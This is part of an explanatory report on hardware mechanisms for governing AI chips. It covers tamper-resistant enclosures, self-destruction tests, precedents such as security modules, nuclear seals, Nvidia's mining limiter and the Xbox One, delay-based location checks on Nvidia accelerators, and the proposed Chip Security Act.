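Petrie and Aarne mention a flexHEG prototype that already measures an accelerator's power use at high resolution, using a separate component outside the accelerator. This covers one of the five sources of information they list for a guarantee processor, and measuring power does not by itself let the device block forbidden work. They give no test results for the prototype.

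A test of such a device would need to measure how often it misses forbidden work and how often it flags permitted work. If the device checked each of 10,000 accelerators once an hour and wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of the readings, inspectors would get 240 false alarms a day. The test would also need an opponent who tries to disguise a training run. Longview was still asking for research on sensors that could distinguish training from ordinary use of a finished model, which suggests that nobody had settled the question by 2025.

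The training records from Mithril Security and EQTY Lab needed no new hardware because the software that produces them uses the trusted execution environments (TEEs) in commercial processors. But those TEEs limited how much a record could cover. In April 2025, Nvidia's early-access version of confidential computing worked on only one server at a time, typically with eight accelerators. Meta's Llama 3 training run used 16,000 accelerators, which would fill 2,000 such servers.

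Nvidia has since extended the protection to a whole rack. According to VentureBeat, the Vera Rubin NVL72, which Nvidia announced in January 2026, encrypts every connection among its 72 accelerators and 36 CPUs. A run on 16,000 accelerators would still need 223 racks, so a complete record would also have to cover the traffic between racks.

The TEE.fail attack is the closest thing to an outside test of these records. It broke the security of the kind of server processor they depend on, though it did not target either company's product.

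### Enclosures and ways to destroy the chip

TamperSec, which develops enclosures for AI hardware, says in a recruitment notice that its product "prevents nanometer modifications at AI chips" and that this stops attackers from extracting data, stealing model weights or disabling governance mechanisms on the chip. The notice was for an engineer to design sensor layers and conductive traces, so the enclosure probably uses some form of the mesh found in older security modules.

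The notice gives no test results to support these claims. A later paper by Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, lists TamperSec's enclosures among "proposed solutions" but does not assess them. A convincing test would give attackers several complete units to practise on, each containing an accelerator running at full power.

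Another team is designing open, tamper-proof hardware that would check rules locally and disable itself after a violation. The team reports that it has shown prototypes at the AI Security Forum and other venues. A demonstration establishes that a device works when its makers operate it, which is a much easier test than giving it to an attacker for a month.

The best-documented enclosure component, an anti-tamper radio by Staat and colleagues, predates flexHEG. In 2021 they published both its successes and its failures at detecting attacks, but they ran the attacks themselves.

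The explosive tests by Florentine F went further than most of this work by using a real accelerator, an Nvidia P100. But the commercial detonators that the talk recommends destroyed the chip in only two of six tests, and the other two successful tests used different explosives. Placement mattered because both types of detonator pulverised the chip in one position and failed to destroy it in another.

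Each successful arrangement had only one trial, which is far too few to support the talk's conclusion that either type can reliably destroy the chip when properly placed. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a method works at least 90 per cent of the time, a tester needs 29 successes in a row. Showing 99 per cent reliability with the same confidence takes 299. The detonators cost only about $9 each, but each trial also needs a chip and a licensed explosives team.

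The US Army Research Laboratory has developed a gentler alternative, an ink containing reactive porous silicon. A manufacturer could print the ink onto electronics, and it would destroy them when triggered. According to *Secure Edge/Internet of Things (SE IoT) Projects*, a list of work funded by the US Department of Defense, the laboratory has $600,000 to make the ink easier to print, extend its shelf life and make its effects consistent. The last goal implies that the effects still vary.

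### Hardened chips for military and industrial use

GUARD, a $4.8 million project on the same DoD list, is closer to a complete protected accelerator. Northrop Grumman, a defence contractor, leads the design and testing of a secure module built around a commercial Nvidia chip. A separate security component would check that the surroundings are safe before letting the accelerator process sensitive information. The module would also resist attempts to read secrets during start-up, and would respond to or recover from threats.

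That arrangement resembles a guarantee processor in that a small trusted part decides whether the large commercial part may work. For governance, the trusted part could allow work only with a valid licence. But GUARD serves forces in the field, who need a small module that uses little power, so the result may not transfer to a data-centre accelerator that gives off 1,200 watts. The module is also meant to protect its military owner's secrets, whereas a governance mechanism has to resist tampering by its owner.

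DoD describes the team's plans and reports no results. The University of Maryland is to analyse the module's vulnerabilities, and Battelle, a research organisation, is to model its security. Both belong to the project, so neither would provide a fully independent test. The team expects to raise the combination of the security component and Nvidia's hardware from readiness level 2 or 3 to level 5. Even if the project succeeds, the combination will be two levels below what the flexHEG memo called for in each part by the end of 2025.

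In November 2026, AMD announced a chip with a tamper sensor built into the package. *AMD launches tamper-resistant Versal chips for security* (Sugue, 2026) reports that AMD bonds a second piece of silicon full of sensors over the entire back of the main die. Attackers often work from the back, because the wiring layers on the front block lasers and probes. If someone damages or removes the protective die, the chip will not start.

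Refusing to start is a better response for governance than erasing a key. The new Versal chips also have several features that Petrie and Aarne want in a guarantee processor, including reconfigurable logic, signatures that resist quantum computers, and circuits that detect voltage disturbances, one of which covers disturbances on two supply lines at once.

The chips are too slow to replace a data-centre accelerator. AMD gives a peak of 369 trillion 8-bit operations a second, less than a fifth of the figure Petrie and Aarne use for an H100. They could more plausibly serve as guarantee processors beside larger accelerators, but states would also want to inspect the design, and AMD's chips are commercial products. All the security claims come from AMD, and outsiders cannot check them yet because AMD does not expect to supply the first samples until the second half of 2027 or start production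 until the first half of 2028. Developers can begin work on the ordinary versions of the chips, which fit the same circuit boards but lack the protective die.

### Recent designs that leave the accelerator alone

Some of the newest proposals avoid the need for a trusted processor on each accelerator. Cankaya and colleagues would put a "secure gateway device" on the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. It would work in five steps:

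1. The device intercepts each packet of data and overwrites any free fields in the header where the owner could hide a message. It also evens out the timing.
2. It hashes the contents and sends only the hash to the verifier.
3. An optical splitter, which has no processor, gives the owner a copy of everything sent to the verifier, so the owner can check that no secrets are leaking.
4. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes, and the owner sends the matching original data to a secure facility.
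5. The facility repeats the declared work and checks that it produces the same hashes.

Both sides contribute to the random values for the first step. Each commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two, so neither side can choose the result. If the declared work accounts for all the data and most of the computing time, the owner can do little hidden work.

Cankaya and colleagues specify the device on paper and expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months. They calculate that storage would not be an obstacle. In a pessimistic case with 100,000 accelerators, the owner would have to store 1,260 petabytes of data a year. The drives would cost about €22.5 million, which they estimate is less than 1 per cent of the cost of such a data centre.

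This approach makes the hardware easier to trust, but the building then has to be secured against tampering. The taps catch only what passes through them, so the design assumes that somebody is monitoring the site for hidden cables and transmitters. It also makes it hard to take the results of secret work off the site but does not prevent the work itself, so an owner who openly breaks an agreement would still have unrestricted accelerators.

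*Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit, proposes adding cheap enclosures and sensors to existing data centres so that servers cannot use hidden transmitters to bypass the taps. The design came out of a three-week research sprint, and nobody has tested it as a system. Cankaya's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a complete system that operators could add to existing machines, but Cankaya calls it a working draft and invites specialists to point out mistakes.

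### Who has paid for the work

ARIA commissioned the three-part flexHEG report of April 2025, which is a design study. The money for building and testing comes from other sources. The Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Good Forever Foundation supported the detonator tests, and Atlas Computing, an organisation that works on flexHEG, helped run the project. The team designing open, tamper-proof hardware says it has raised philanthropic seed funding.

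Longview's 2025 call for proposals offered between $2 million and $10 million in total. It favoured mechanisms that could be ready within one to five years, preferably through firmware updates or parts added to existing chips. It asked for location checks, power sensors, prototypes of offline licensing that work with current Nvidia hardware, and devices that limit how fast data can leave a server, which would make a model's weights harder to steal.

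Longview wanted enclosure designs that fit leading Nvidia accelerators with little loss of performance. Applicants would have to answer the questions about size, cooling and repair that Petrie and Aarne had left open, and nothing in the call suggests that an existing product had answered them.

It also offered to pay testers to attack secure boot, protected memory and attestation on chips such as the H100, looking especially for flaws that nobody can repair after manufacture. The testers would also try to break the new devices, working closely with the developers so they could find flaws quickly. A rival state would probably want a second test by people with no connection to the builders.

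Longview expected its grants to help mainly against covert adversaries, and thought probably nobody could prevent overt ones from tampering successfully. Applicants could still propose plans for a larger government programme on tamper resistance.

The call also mentioned a possible seed grant for the new flexHEG organisation, again of $2 million to $10 million. GUARD's budget for one module falls in the same range. Petrie and Aarne's plan for a complete version assumes $10 million to $100 million, so the largest seed grant would only match their lowest figure.

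### What is still missing

The table sets out the stage each part has reached and whether anyone outside the project has attacked it.

| Component | Stage reached | Independent test | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power-measuring device | Prototype exists | None reported | Petrie and Aarne |
| Signed training records | Software in development in 2025, using commercial TEEs | TEE.fail broke server processors of the kind they rely on | Petrie and Aarne; Chuang and colleagues |
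| TamperSec's enclosure | Product in development | None reported | TamperSec |
| Open, tamper-proof hardware | Prototypes shown at events | None reported | The team's own statement |
| Radio tamper sensor | Laboratory system tested in a running server | None reported, as the researchers ran the attacks | Staat and colleagues |
| Explosive self-destruction | Eight tests, with no tamper sensor attached | None reported | Florentine F |
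| Reactive silicon ink | Material under development | None reported | DoD |
| GUARD secure module | Prototype planned | Analysis planned by project partners | DoD |
| Versal chip with protective die | Announced, with samples expected in late 2027 | Not yet possible | Sugue |
| Secure gateway device | Written specification | Nothing to test yet | Cankaya and colleagues |

The same accounts describe no working version of the following parts of a complete flexHEG system:

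- an interlock that reads an accelerator's data as it passes and blocks work that breaks the rules
- a guarantee processor, made to a published design, that outsiders have compared with that design
- an enclosure that cools a modern accelerator at full power and permanently disables it when someone breaks in
- a count of operations that the devices keep correctly across a large cluster
- automatic checks for more complicated rules, such as a ban on a particular training method

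Combining the parts would raise problems that testing each part separately cannot reveal. For example, occasional false alarms are tolerable when a tamper sensor only sends an alert. If the sensor can destroy the chip, each false alarm costs the owner an accelerator worth perhaps $30,000. At one false alarm per device every 100 years, an owner of 100,000 accelerators would lose about 1,000 a year, worth about $30 million.

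If one enclosure runs for ten days without a false alarm, the true rate could still be as high as three every ten days, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. To show that the rate is below one per enclosure every 100 years, the builders would have to run about 300 enclosures for a year without a false alarm.

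## The record of protected hardware in everyday use

Nobody has used on-chip governance at scale, so it has no record against real attackers, but other protected hardware does. Banks keep keys in tamper-responsive security modules, nuclear inspectors put seals on containers, and companies have sold millions of graphics cards and games consoles with restrictions that some buyers wanted to remove.

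These histories cover years of use, which a laboratory test cannot, but nobody counted the attempts to break the devices. A device with no known break may have been strong, may have faced few serious attempts, or may have been broken by someone who kept quiet.

### Security modules with the highest US rating

FIPS 140 is the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, the devices that store keys and use them to encrypt and sign. A laboratory tests the module, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) reviews the results with its Canadian counterpart.

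The standard has four levels. According to a 2021 summary of the FIPS 140-2 version by Utimaco, which makes such modules, Level 1 requires only production-grade equipment and Level 2 requires locks or tamper evidence. A Level 3 module must detect and respond to the opening of its covers and doors. Level 4 extends this protection to an envelope around the module, so drilling through a side should trigger the same response as lifting the lid. It also covers voltages and temperatures outside the normal range. Under the newer FIPS 140-3, a Level 4 module must erase its sensitive data as soon as it detects an attempted breach, according to SecureW2's *FIPS 140-3 Explained*.

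A Level 4 rating does not measure how much money or time an attacker would need, and it does not cover some attacks. NIST's *Certificate #4558* (2023) gives the IBM 4770, a card that plugs into a server, an overall Level 4 but marks "mitigation of other attacks" as not applicable. FIPS 140-2 uses that category for attacks it has no standard test for, such as side-channel attacks, so the rating is not evidence that the card resists them, though it may well do so.

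Petrie and Aarne counted four Level 4 devices in April 2025, from IBM and a smaller company, Private Machines. It is unclear whether any product holds the rating today. The certificate for Private Machines' ENFORCER R1 expired on 23 May 2026, according to its entry in sec-certs, a database of security certificates. NIST scheduled all remaining FIPS 140-2 validations to move to its historical list on 21 September 2026, so a current rating now requires a certificate under FIPS 140-3.

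NIST's *Modules In Process List* (2026) shows two versions of the IBM 4770 still under review on 30 November, without giving their level. The *FIPS 140 MIP entry* from sec-certs (2025) shows the next Private Machines model, the ENFORCER R2, waiting for review in September 2025. The R2 is not among the 172 modules named in NIST's November list, but the list includes nine others without names. None of this makes the older devices easier to break, since an IBM 4770 has the same enclosure as before.

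Certification also fits poorly with frequent updates. The IBM 4770's security policy, which sec-certs reproduces, covers fixed configurations and does not allow firmware updates under the validation. NIST's certificate lists two firmware releases, one from the initial validation in August 2023 and one from an update in March 2025. A flexHEG device that needed new firmware every three months would have gone through about six releases between those dates.

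Petrie and Aarne knew of no public break of the Level 4 devices on sale in 2025. This is weaker evidence of security against attackers who would keep a success secret. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose an analyst starts with even odds that academics can break a device, and thinks that if they can, there is an 80 per cent chance the public would have heard about it. Hearing nothing lowers the probability that they can from 50 to 17 per cent. If the analyst starts with the same odds for a state, whose attack would have only a 5 per cent chance of becoming public, hearing nothing lowers the probability only to 49 per cent.

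Outsiders also have little information to work from, because the manufacturers publish almost nothing about their tamper protection. The modules usually sit in guarded buildings, and the owners of those buildings want the keys to stay safe. A thief may do better by bribing an employee or looking for a software flaw. The Cambridge researchers used a software flaw to extract keys from the older IBM 4758 without touching its case.

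### Seals and cameras in nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert declared nuclear material to weapons. Its inspectors count and measure the material and compare the results with the operator's records. They seal containers and rooms so they do not have to remeasure everything on the next visit, and cameras record the places where people could move material. Inspectors return one common type of metal seal to headquarters after use, and staff there compare the marks inside it with images taken before use.

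The Vulnerability Assessment Team at Los Alamos National Laboratory spent more than a decade attacking seals. It counts a seal as defeated when an attacker opens it and then reseals, using the original seal or a counterfeit, without anyone noticing. According to the laboratory's *Tamper Indicating Seals* (2006), defeating a seal is mostly about fooling people.

An early study, *Vulnerability assessment of passive tamper-indicating seals*, examined 79 seal designs, some of them in use or under consideration for nuclear security, and found fast, simple ways to defeat all of them. Later results, in slides from Security Laboratories (2006), cover 244 designs, about 19 per cent of which had a role in nuclear safeguards.

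| Attacks on 244 seal designs | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Time taken | 1.4 minutes | 43 seconds |
| Cost of tools and supplies | $78 | $5 |
| Cost of each further attack | 62 cents | 9 cents |

Expensive seals did little better than cheap ones. Prices varied by a factor of 10,000, but each extra dollar added only about 0.27 seconds to the attack time. The correlation between price and attack time was 0.10, so price explained about 1 per cent of the variation.

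If each took the mean time, one person could open and reseal 10,000 enclosures in 233 hours, or about six working weeks, using $6,200 worth of materials. That weakens Petrie and Aarne's view that it would be difficult to break seals across much of a data centre without anyone noticing. The difficulty would have to come from the cameras and witnesses. Petrie and Aarne mention only Cold War seals as breakable, citing Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco's *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices* (2002), but the Los Alamos tests also included modern electronic seals.

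All these figures come from one team of specialists, and a seal for accelerators could be better than the ones they tested. The team thought small, cheap changes would greatly improve many designs. But Johnston (2006) warns in *Some Comments on Choosing Seals & on PSA Label Seals* that manufacturers and users typically overestimate how hard their seals are to defeat. A regulator should therefore have outsiders attack a seal before relying on it.

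Inspectors still use seals because a cheat must also get past other safeguards. As Los Alamos National Laboratory points out, one defeated seal does not mean the security programme has failed. Suppose a state has a 90 per cent chance of resealing a container unnoticed, a 50 per cent chance of evading the camera and a 50 per cent chance of hiding the loss from the next count. If these chances are independent, its chance of getting past all three is 22.5 per cent.

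Inspectors of data centres could count accelerators in the same way, but a count would reveal only missing chips, not altered ones. A state has to take nuclear material away to misuse it, whereas an owner can unlock an accelerator and put it back in its rack without changing the count.

North Korea became an overt adversary in December 2002, when it removed IAEA seals, disabled the cameras at its Yongbyon nuclear site and expelled the inspectors. Other governments knew immediately, but North Korea kept the nuclear material and tested a weapon in 2006.

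### Nvidia's limiter on cryptocurrency mining

The closest commercial precedent is a limiter on Nvidia's GeForce RTX 3060, a graphics card for games launched in February 2021. The limiter detected the calculations used to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum and roughly halved their speed. Miners were buying up graphics cards, and Nvidia wanted to leave more for gamers. It added the limiter to other new cards that spring. According to Nvidia, the chip, its firmware and the driver (the software through which a computer controls the card) checked one another, which was supposed to stop owners from removing the limiter.

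Within about a month, Nvidia accidentally released a test driver that switched the limiter off on some RTX 3060 cards. The company withdrew it, but copies remained online. Developers of mining software then recovered part of the lost speed by avoiding fully triggering the limiter, and by May 2022 they claimed to have recovered all of it. The limiter had lasted about 15 months, or a few weeks for owners who could use the test driver. Ethereum stopped relying on mining that September, and Nvidia dropped the limiter soon afterwards.

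Miners did not have to open the card for any of this. A few programmers did the work and everyone else downloaded the result, so the cost per card was close to zero.

Mechanisms that classify a chip's workload could fail in the same way. The limiter had to distinguish mining from games, and a flexHEG device might have to distinguish training from ordinary use of a finished model. In both cases, the owner can keep changing the program until the chip misclassifies it. Petrie's licences avoid this problem because they do not depend on the type of workload, but the chipmaker could still accidentally sign a release that omits the licence check. Review by several parties would make that mistake less likely.

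Nvidia had less reason to defend its mining limiter than a government would have to defend an export control, because the miners were paying customers and no regulator required the restriction. The limiter also had no equivalent of an expiring licence, so a miner with a driver that bypassed it could keep using that driver.

### A games console that held for twelve years

Microsoft's Xbox One resisted attacks by its owners for much longer. It went on sale in November 2013, and the first public, repeatable break of its hardware defences was presented in 2026, according to TechSpot (2026). Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* (2026) attributes this resistance to the console's several layers of defence, hardened start-up process and strong cryptography.

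The Xbox One's designers could learn from earlier consoles. In 2019, the security engineer Tony Chen explained how his team had improved on previous Xbox systems, according to Pure Xbox (2026). Hackers had broken the Xbox 360 by interfering with its reset signal, but this attack no longer worked on the Xbox One. Security researcher Markus Gaasedelen eventually broke the Xbox One's security by disturbing the processor's supply voltage during start-up. He could not see what the chip was doing, so he first had to develop new tools to observe it, according to Schneier on Security's *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked* (2026).

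The attack on the Xbox One lets an owner run unsigned code at every level of the system. Microsoft cannot repair the flaw because it is in the chip's fixed start-up code. But the attack works only on the original version of the console, and TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked* (2026) calls it impractical for widespread use.

Attackers had less to gain from this console than from an AI accelerator. Its sales were modest (OpenCritic, 2026). From 2016, Microsoft let owners run their own programs in a separate developer mode, and many of the console's games were also available on PCs, where they were easier to copy. Microsoft could also require up-to-date firmware for online play, which gave owners a reason to install fixes.

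The price of the device also affects which attacks are worthwhile. An attack that is impractical for a console could be routine in a data centre. If it took $500 of equipment and labour to break each machine, that would equal the launch price of an Xbox One but less than 2 per cent of the price of a $30,000 accelerator.

The Xbox One is also an exception. Hackers eventually got into other consoles from the same period, so judging by the one that lasted longest overstates how well this kind of protection usually works. A shorter delay could still be useful for AI chips. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate by Epoch AI, a research institute, that an older generation of accelerators stops being useful for frontier development 2.7 to 3.9 years after a new one appears.

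### How governed AI chips compare

| Device | Attacker and motive | Value of one device | Repairs after sale | Inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 4 module | Thieves who want the keys, while the owner defends them | Thousands of dollars, though the keys may be worth far more | Possible, and the owner wants them | By the owner's staff and auditors |
| Nuclear seal | A state that wants to divert material | Often very little, though the material could go into a weapon | Inspectors can fit a new seal | Regular, by agreement |
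| Mining limiter | Owners who want more income from mining | Hundreds of dollars, plus the extra income | New drivers, which owners could avoid | None |
| Xbox One | Owners who want free games or their own software | A few hundred dollars | Online updates, except to start-up code | None in person |
| Governed AI chip | An owner, possibly a state, who wants unrestricted computing | About $30,000, plus the value of what it can compute | Updates that licences can enforce, except to start-up code | Only where a law or treaty provides for it |

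In a critical essay, Rohlf (2024) compares on-chip governance to digital rights management, the technology that restricts the copying of films and games. CNAS had cited the iPhone's security processor as a success. Rohlf agrees that it has largely resisted attack, but expects an adversary to invest far more in defeating export controls than anyone has spent on unlocking phones. The same objection applies to the Xbox One and Level 4 modules, whose years without a public break do not predict how long a governance mechanism would last against a state that owns the chips.

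Their failures are better evidence, because the attackers needed so little. Attackers defeated the seals with $5 worth of tools and the limiter with mining software, and a state can obtain both. Rohlf argues that the cost of an attack should rise at least in proportion to the number of chips. The limiter did not meet this standard. The Xbox One came closer because each console needs its own physical attack, and its designers achieved this in a cheap consumer product.

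Rohlf also warns that a mechanism protects nothing if the adversary can get equally capable chips that lack it. Miners could buy older Nvidia cards or cards from AMD, and good tamper resistance would not have changed this.

The Xbox One's flaw suggests that chipmakers should focus their pre-sale testing on the start-up code. Nuclear safeguards offer a model for verification, but they work only while the state lets inspectors in. An exporting government could make inspections a condition of sale without waiting for a new chip design.

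## Location checks on Nvidia chips

Location reporting is closer to routine use than any other on-chip governance function. Nvidia already offers software that can indicate which country an accelerator is in, and in November 2026 it announced that some foreign cloud companies would have to use the software. Congress is close to requiring some form of tracking for exported AI chips.

Satellite navigation is an unreliable way to check a chip's location. Its signals often cannot get through the walls of a data centre, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains. An owner can also fake a GPS signal with about $200 of equipment, according to *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report by Brass and Aarne for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They instead recommend measuring how long a chip takes to answer a message.

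### How a delay limits the distance

The check relies on landmark servers, which are trusted computers in known places. It takes four steps:

1. A landmark server sends the chip a new random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends the signature back.
3. The server stops the clock and checks the signature against the chip's public key.
4. It converts the delay into a maximum distance.

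Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, the figure used in *AI Compute Governance*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. If *T* is the round-trip time and *v* the speed of the signal, the greatest possible distance is

$$d = \frac{vT}{2}$$

If a reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal had at most 5 milliseconds to travel each way, so whatever signed the number is within 1,000 kilometres. *T* also includes the time the chip spends signing. Each millisecond of signing adds 100 kilometres to the estimate, so this delay never makes the chip look closer than it is.

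How quickly a chip must reply depends on how far the landmark is from forbidden territory. Singapore is roughly 2,000 kilometres from Hainan, the nearest large part of China, so a landmark there can show that a chip is outside China if the reply arrives within 20 milliseconds. The Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest point, so a landmark on the Taiwanese side would need a reply within 1.3 milliseconds, which is impossible if the chip takes longer than that to sign.

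Internet traffic takes detours and waits in routers, so a chip usually looks farther away than it is, even without tampering. An unsigned outline, also titled *Location Verification for AI Chips* and informed by interviews with seven professors, describes how to correct for this. The landmarks time messages to one another and use the results to draw a curve that converts delay into distance, with about 95 per cent of the observed distances below it. Each landmark then measures the delay to the chip about 20 times and keeps the shortest. Combining the distances from several landmarks gives a region where the chip probably is.

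A 2022 study by Kohls and Diaz estimated locations in Europe with a median error of under 100 kilometres, using 80 landmarks. In *BFT-PoLoc* (2024), Sheng, Sevani and colleagues report similar precision across much of the area they tested, mainly in the United States, with a method that tolerates some dishonest landmarks. Europe and the United States have dense networks. In countries with fewer cables, internet providers may send domestic traffic through another country, so regulators would need to test accuracy separately in the places where smugglers operate.

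### Relays and private cables

Suppose an owner moves an accelerator from Kuala Lumpur to Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometres away, and leaves an ordinary computer in Kuala Lumpur to respond to location checks in its place. That computer cannot sign the random number because it does not have the private key, and it cannot reuse an old signature because the number is different each time. It has to forward the number to Shenzhen and wait for the signed reply, which takes at least 25 milliseconds. A VPN or proxy also adds delay, because it passes traffic through another computer.

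The check can therefore prove that the signer is near a landmark, but not that it is far away, because a slow reply might come from a smuggled chip or from a compliant data centre with a poor connection. Regulators would have to ask owners to show that each chip is close to its approved site, and investigate any cases where they cannot.

Brass and Aarne warn that a chip's owner could lease dark fibre, which is unused optical cable, to avoid the usual congestion and detours. A landmark that uses typical network speeds to convert delay into distance could then underestimate how far away the chip is. If a 10-millisecond round trip in some region normally means 500 kilometres, a chip 1,000 kilometres away on a straight private cable could appear to be only 500 kilometres away.

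A regulator can avoid this mistake by using the physical limit on signal speed instead of typical speeds. It would then need more landmarks, because compliant chips would have to be close enough to one to pass despite ordinary network delays. The limit should also allow for radio links, which carry signals at nearly 300 kilometres per millisecond. At that speed, a reply with a 10-millisecond round trip could come from 1,500 kilometres away, and the threshold for Singapore falls from 20 milliseconds to about 13.

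The landmarks need protection too, since anyone who controls one can record a false time. If the chip itself measures its distance from the landmarks, for example to decide whether it may start, its owner could imitate the servers it contacts, as an engineer points out in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*. The chip would then have to check the servers' identities before relying on the delay.

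### Keeping the key in the accelerator

The delay shows where the key was used, which is the accelerator's location only if the key has never left the accelerator. An owner who extracts the key can copy it to a cheap computer in Kuala Lumpur, which will answer within a millisecond while the accelerator runs in Shenzhen. Adding landmarks does not help, because they would all receive valid signatures from Kuala Lumpur.

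In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying each accelerator by its hardware characteristics instead of a stored key. In small tests, their prototype recognised accelerators it had seen before with up to 100 per cent accuracy. These tests do not show whether the method could pick out one accelerator among 100,000, or whether an owner could imitate a fingerprint.

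Extracting keys takes more work when each chip has its own. The smuggler who reportedly sent 2,400 chips to China through Malaysia would have needed 2,400 keys to make all the chips appear to have stayed in Malaysia.

A careless design could let the owner cheat without extracting any key. Most accelerators cannot run the network protocol themselves, so the server's CPU handles the messages. The unsigned outline says that the CPU must only relay messages the accelerator has signed. If the CPU instead answered the timed message itself and fetched the signed identity report separately, the owner could keep the CPU in Kuala Lumpur and the accelerator in Shenzhen, because the report would not be timed. Chuang and colleagues used a similar substitution in TEE.fail.

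### From H100 demonstrations to Fleet Intelligence

Researchers have demonstrated delay-based location checks on Nvidia's H100. The demonstration used servers from Google Cloud Run, a commercial service, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. This suggests that regulators could rent landmark servers instead of building them. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) calls the prototype rudimentary. The prototype shows that a chip already on sale can sign the messages used in these checks and that ordinary servers can time them. Neither source mentions a test against an owner trying to cheat.

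Nvidia's own location-checking software became public in December 2025. TRT World reported that an Nvidia official said the software would estimate a chip's location from the communication delay to Nvidia's servers. In *Opt-In NVIDIA Software Enables Data Center Fleet Management*, Nvidia presented it as an optional way for data centres to monitor their equipment. The company confirmed to Reuters that the tool could show which country a chip was in, but did not say whether it would work against smuggling.

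The product, Fleet Intelligence, became generally available in May 2026. According to Nvidia's technical introduction, the operator installs a small program, called an agent, on each server. The agent collects readings such as temperature, power use and faults, and sends them to Nvidia's cloud service. It can read the server's settings but not change them. Nvidia has published the agent's source code. Once a day, or on request, the agent also obtains signed measurements from the accelerator. Another Nvidia service compares these with the expected values and returns a pass or a fail.

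That introduction explains how the service checks a chip's identity and configuration, but not how it locates the chip. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that Nvidia has not said exactly how it will verify locations during audits. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the accelerator signs the timed message itself. A signed report that may arrive at any time would not prevent the substitution described above.

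Fleet Intelligence can monitor Hopper chips such as the H100, but it supports attestation only on the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. An owner of H100s who controls the server could send false readings, and Nvidia would have no signature from the chip to check them against.

### Who has to use it

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said that it would require "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in AI computing) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. They would use the tool to show which chips they have, and where, to auditors from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that Nvidia will also keep visiting customers' sites.

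Nvidia says the software already covers more than 100,000 data-centre accelerators. It gave this figure when it announced the requirement, so the figure mostly reflects customers who had chosen the software voluntarily. It is good evidence that willing owners can run the software at that scale, but it provides little evidence about unwilling ones. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has not disclosed any penalties for refusing.

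The main incentive to adopt the tool is access to more chips. An executive at one of Nvidia's resellers told Martin that his company would adopt it if it helped customers in Malaysia get approval. This incentive should be strong for a cloud company that wants to keep buying from Nvidia and fears exposure, but much weaker for a shell company that plans to exist for a few months. Grunewald told Transformer that smugglers usually import the chips legally into a third country, relabel them and ship them to China, after which the shell companies disappear. He said shipments range from a handful of accelerators to 10,000.

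Those smugglers can avoid the timing check by leaving the agent off the server, since the accelerator will still run at full speed. Chips in transit or in a warehouse cannot respond to the check either, so Avellar and Grunewald warn that the method would miss any diversion before installation. A register of exported chips would show that 10,000 of them had never reported, but by then they might be in use in another country.

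Brass and Aarne expect that combining a register with delay checks would make cheating at scale impractical for most non-state attackers. That seems plausible for owners who want to keep faking a chip's location, but a state that openly ignores export controls would not let its chips respond to the checks at all.

A customer in China can also avoid smuggling by renting accelerators in a country where they are allowed. The location check would correctly show that the accelerators had not moved. In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued separate rules on such remote access, including licence requirements for chips sent to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil.

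### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would turn location checks from a supplier's condition into a legal requirement. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) reported that eight House members followed with their own version on 15 May. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026.

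The Chip Security Act's wording has changed between versions. The original would have taken effect 180 days after enactment. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (July 2025) accepted several methods of verifying location, including audits at the buyer's site, certificates from American companies that keep control of their chips, and timed messages from landmark servers. An amendment the House published in August 2025 gave the Commerce Department a year to require location verification by "feasible and appropriate" technology. Huizenga (2026), an amendment from June, would have the department first assess the possible mechanisms and report to Congress.

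By early December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The defence bill had not yet passed. Under the version Eastland describes, the Commerce Department would require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. The Standard reports that chipmakers would also have to tell the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users.

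An owner's own inventory gives much less assurance of where chips are than a timed signature from each chip. The Commerce Department would have to decide how determined a cheater the location check must withstand.

### The industry's objections

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, has opposed the bill since its early months. In July 2025 it joined other trade groups in asking Congress for a full review of feasibility and standards before passing any legislation. In March 2026 it called the requirements new, untested and potentially unworkable, according to Infobae, citing MIT Technology Review.

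The Center for AI Safety, an advocacy group that supports the bill, replied that Nvidia had already described software-based location verification as "technically feasible to develop". It also objected to the trade groups' demand that somebody first validate the technology at the scale of a global deployment, which nobody could do without deploying it.

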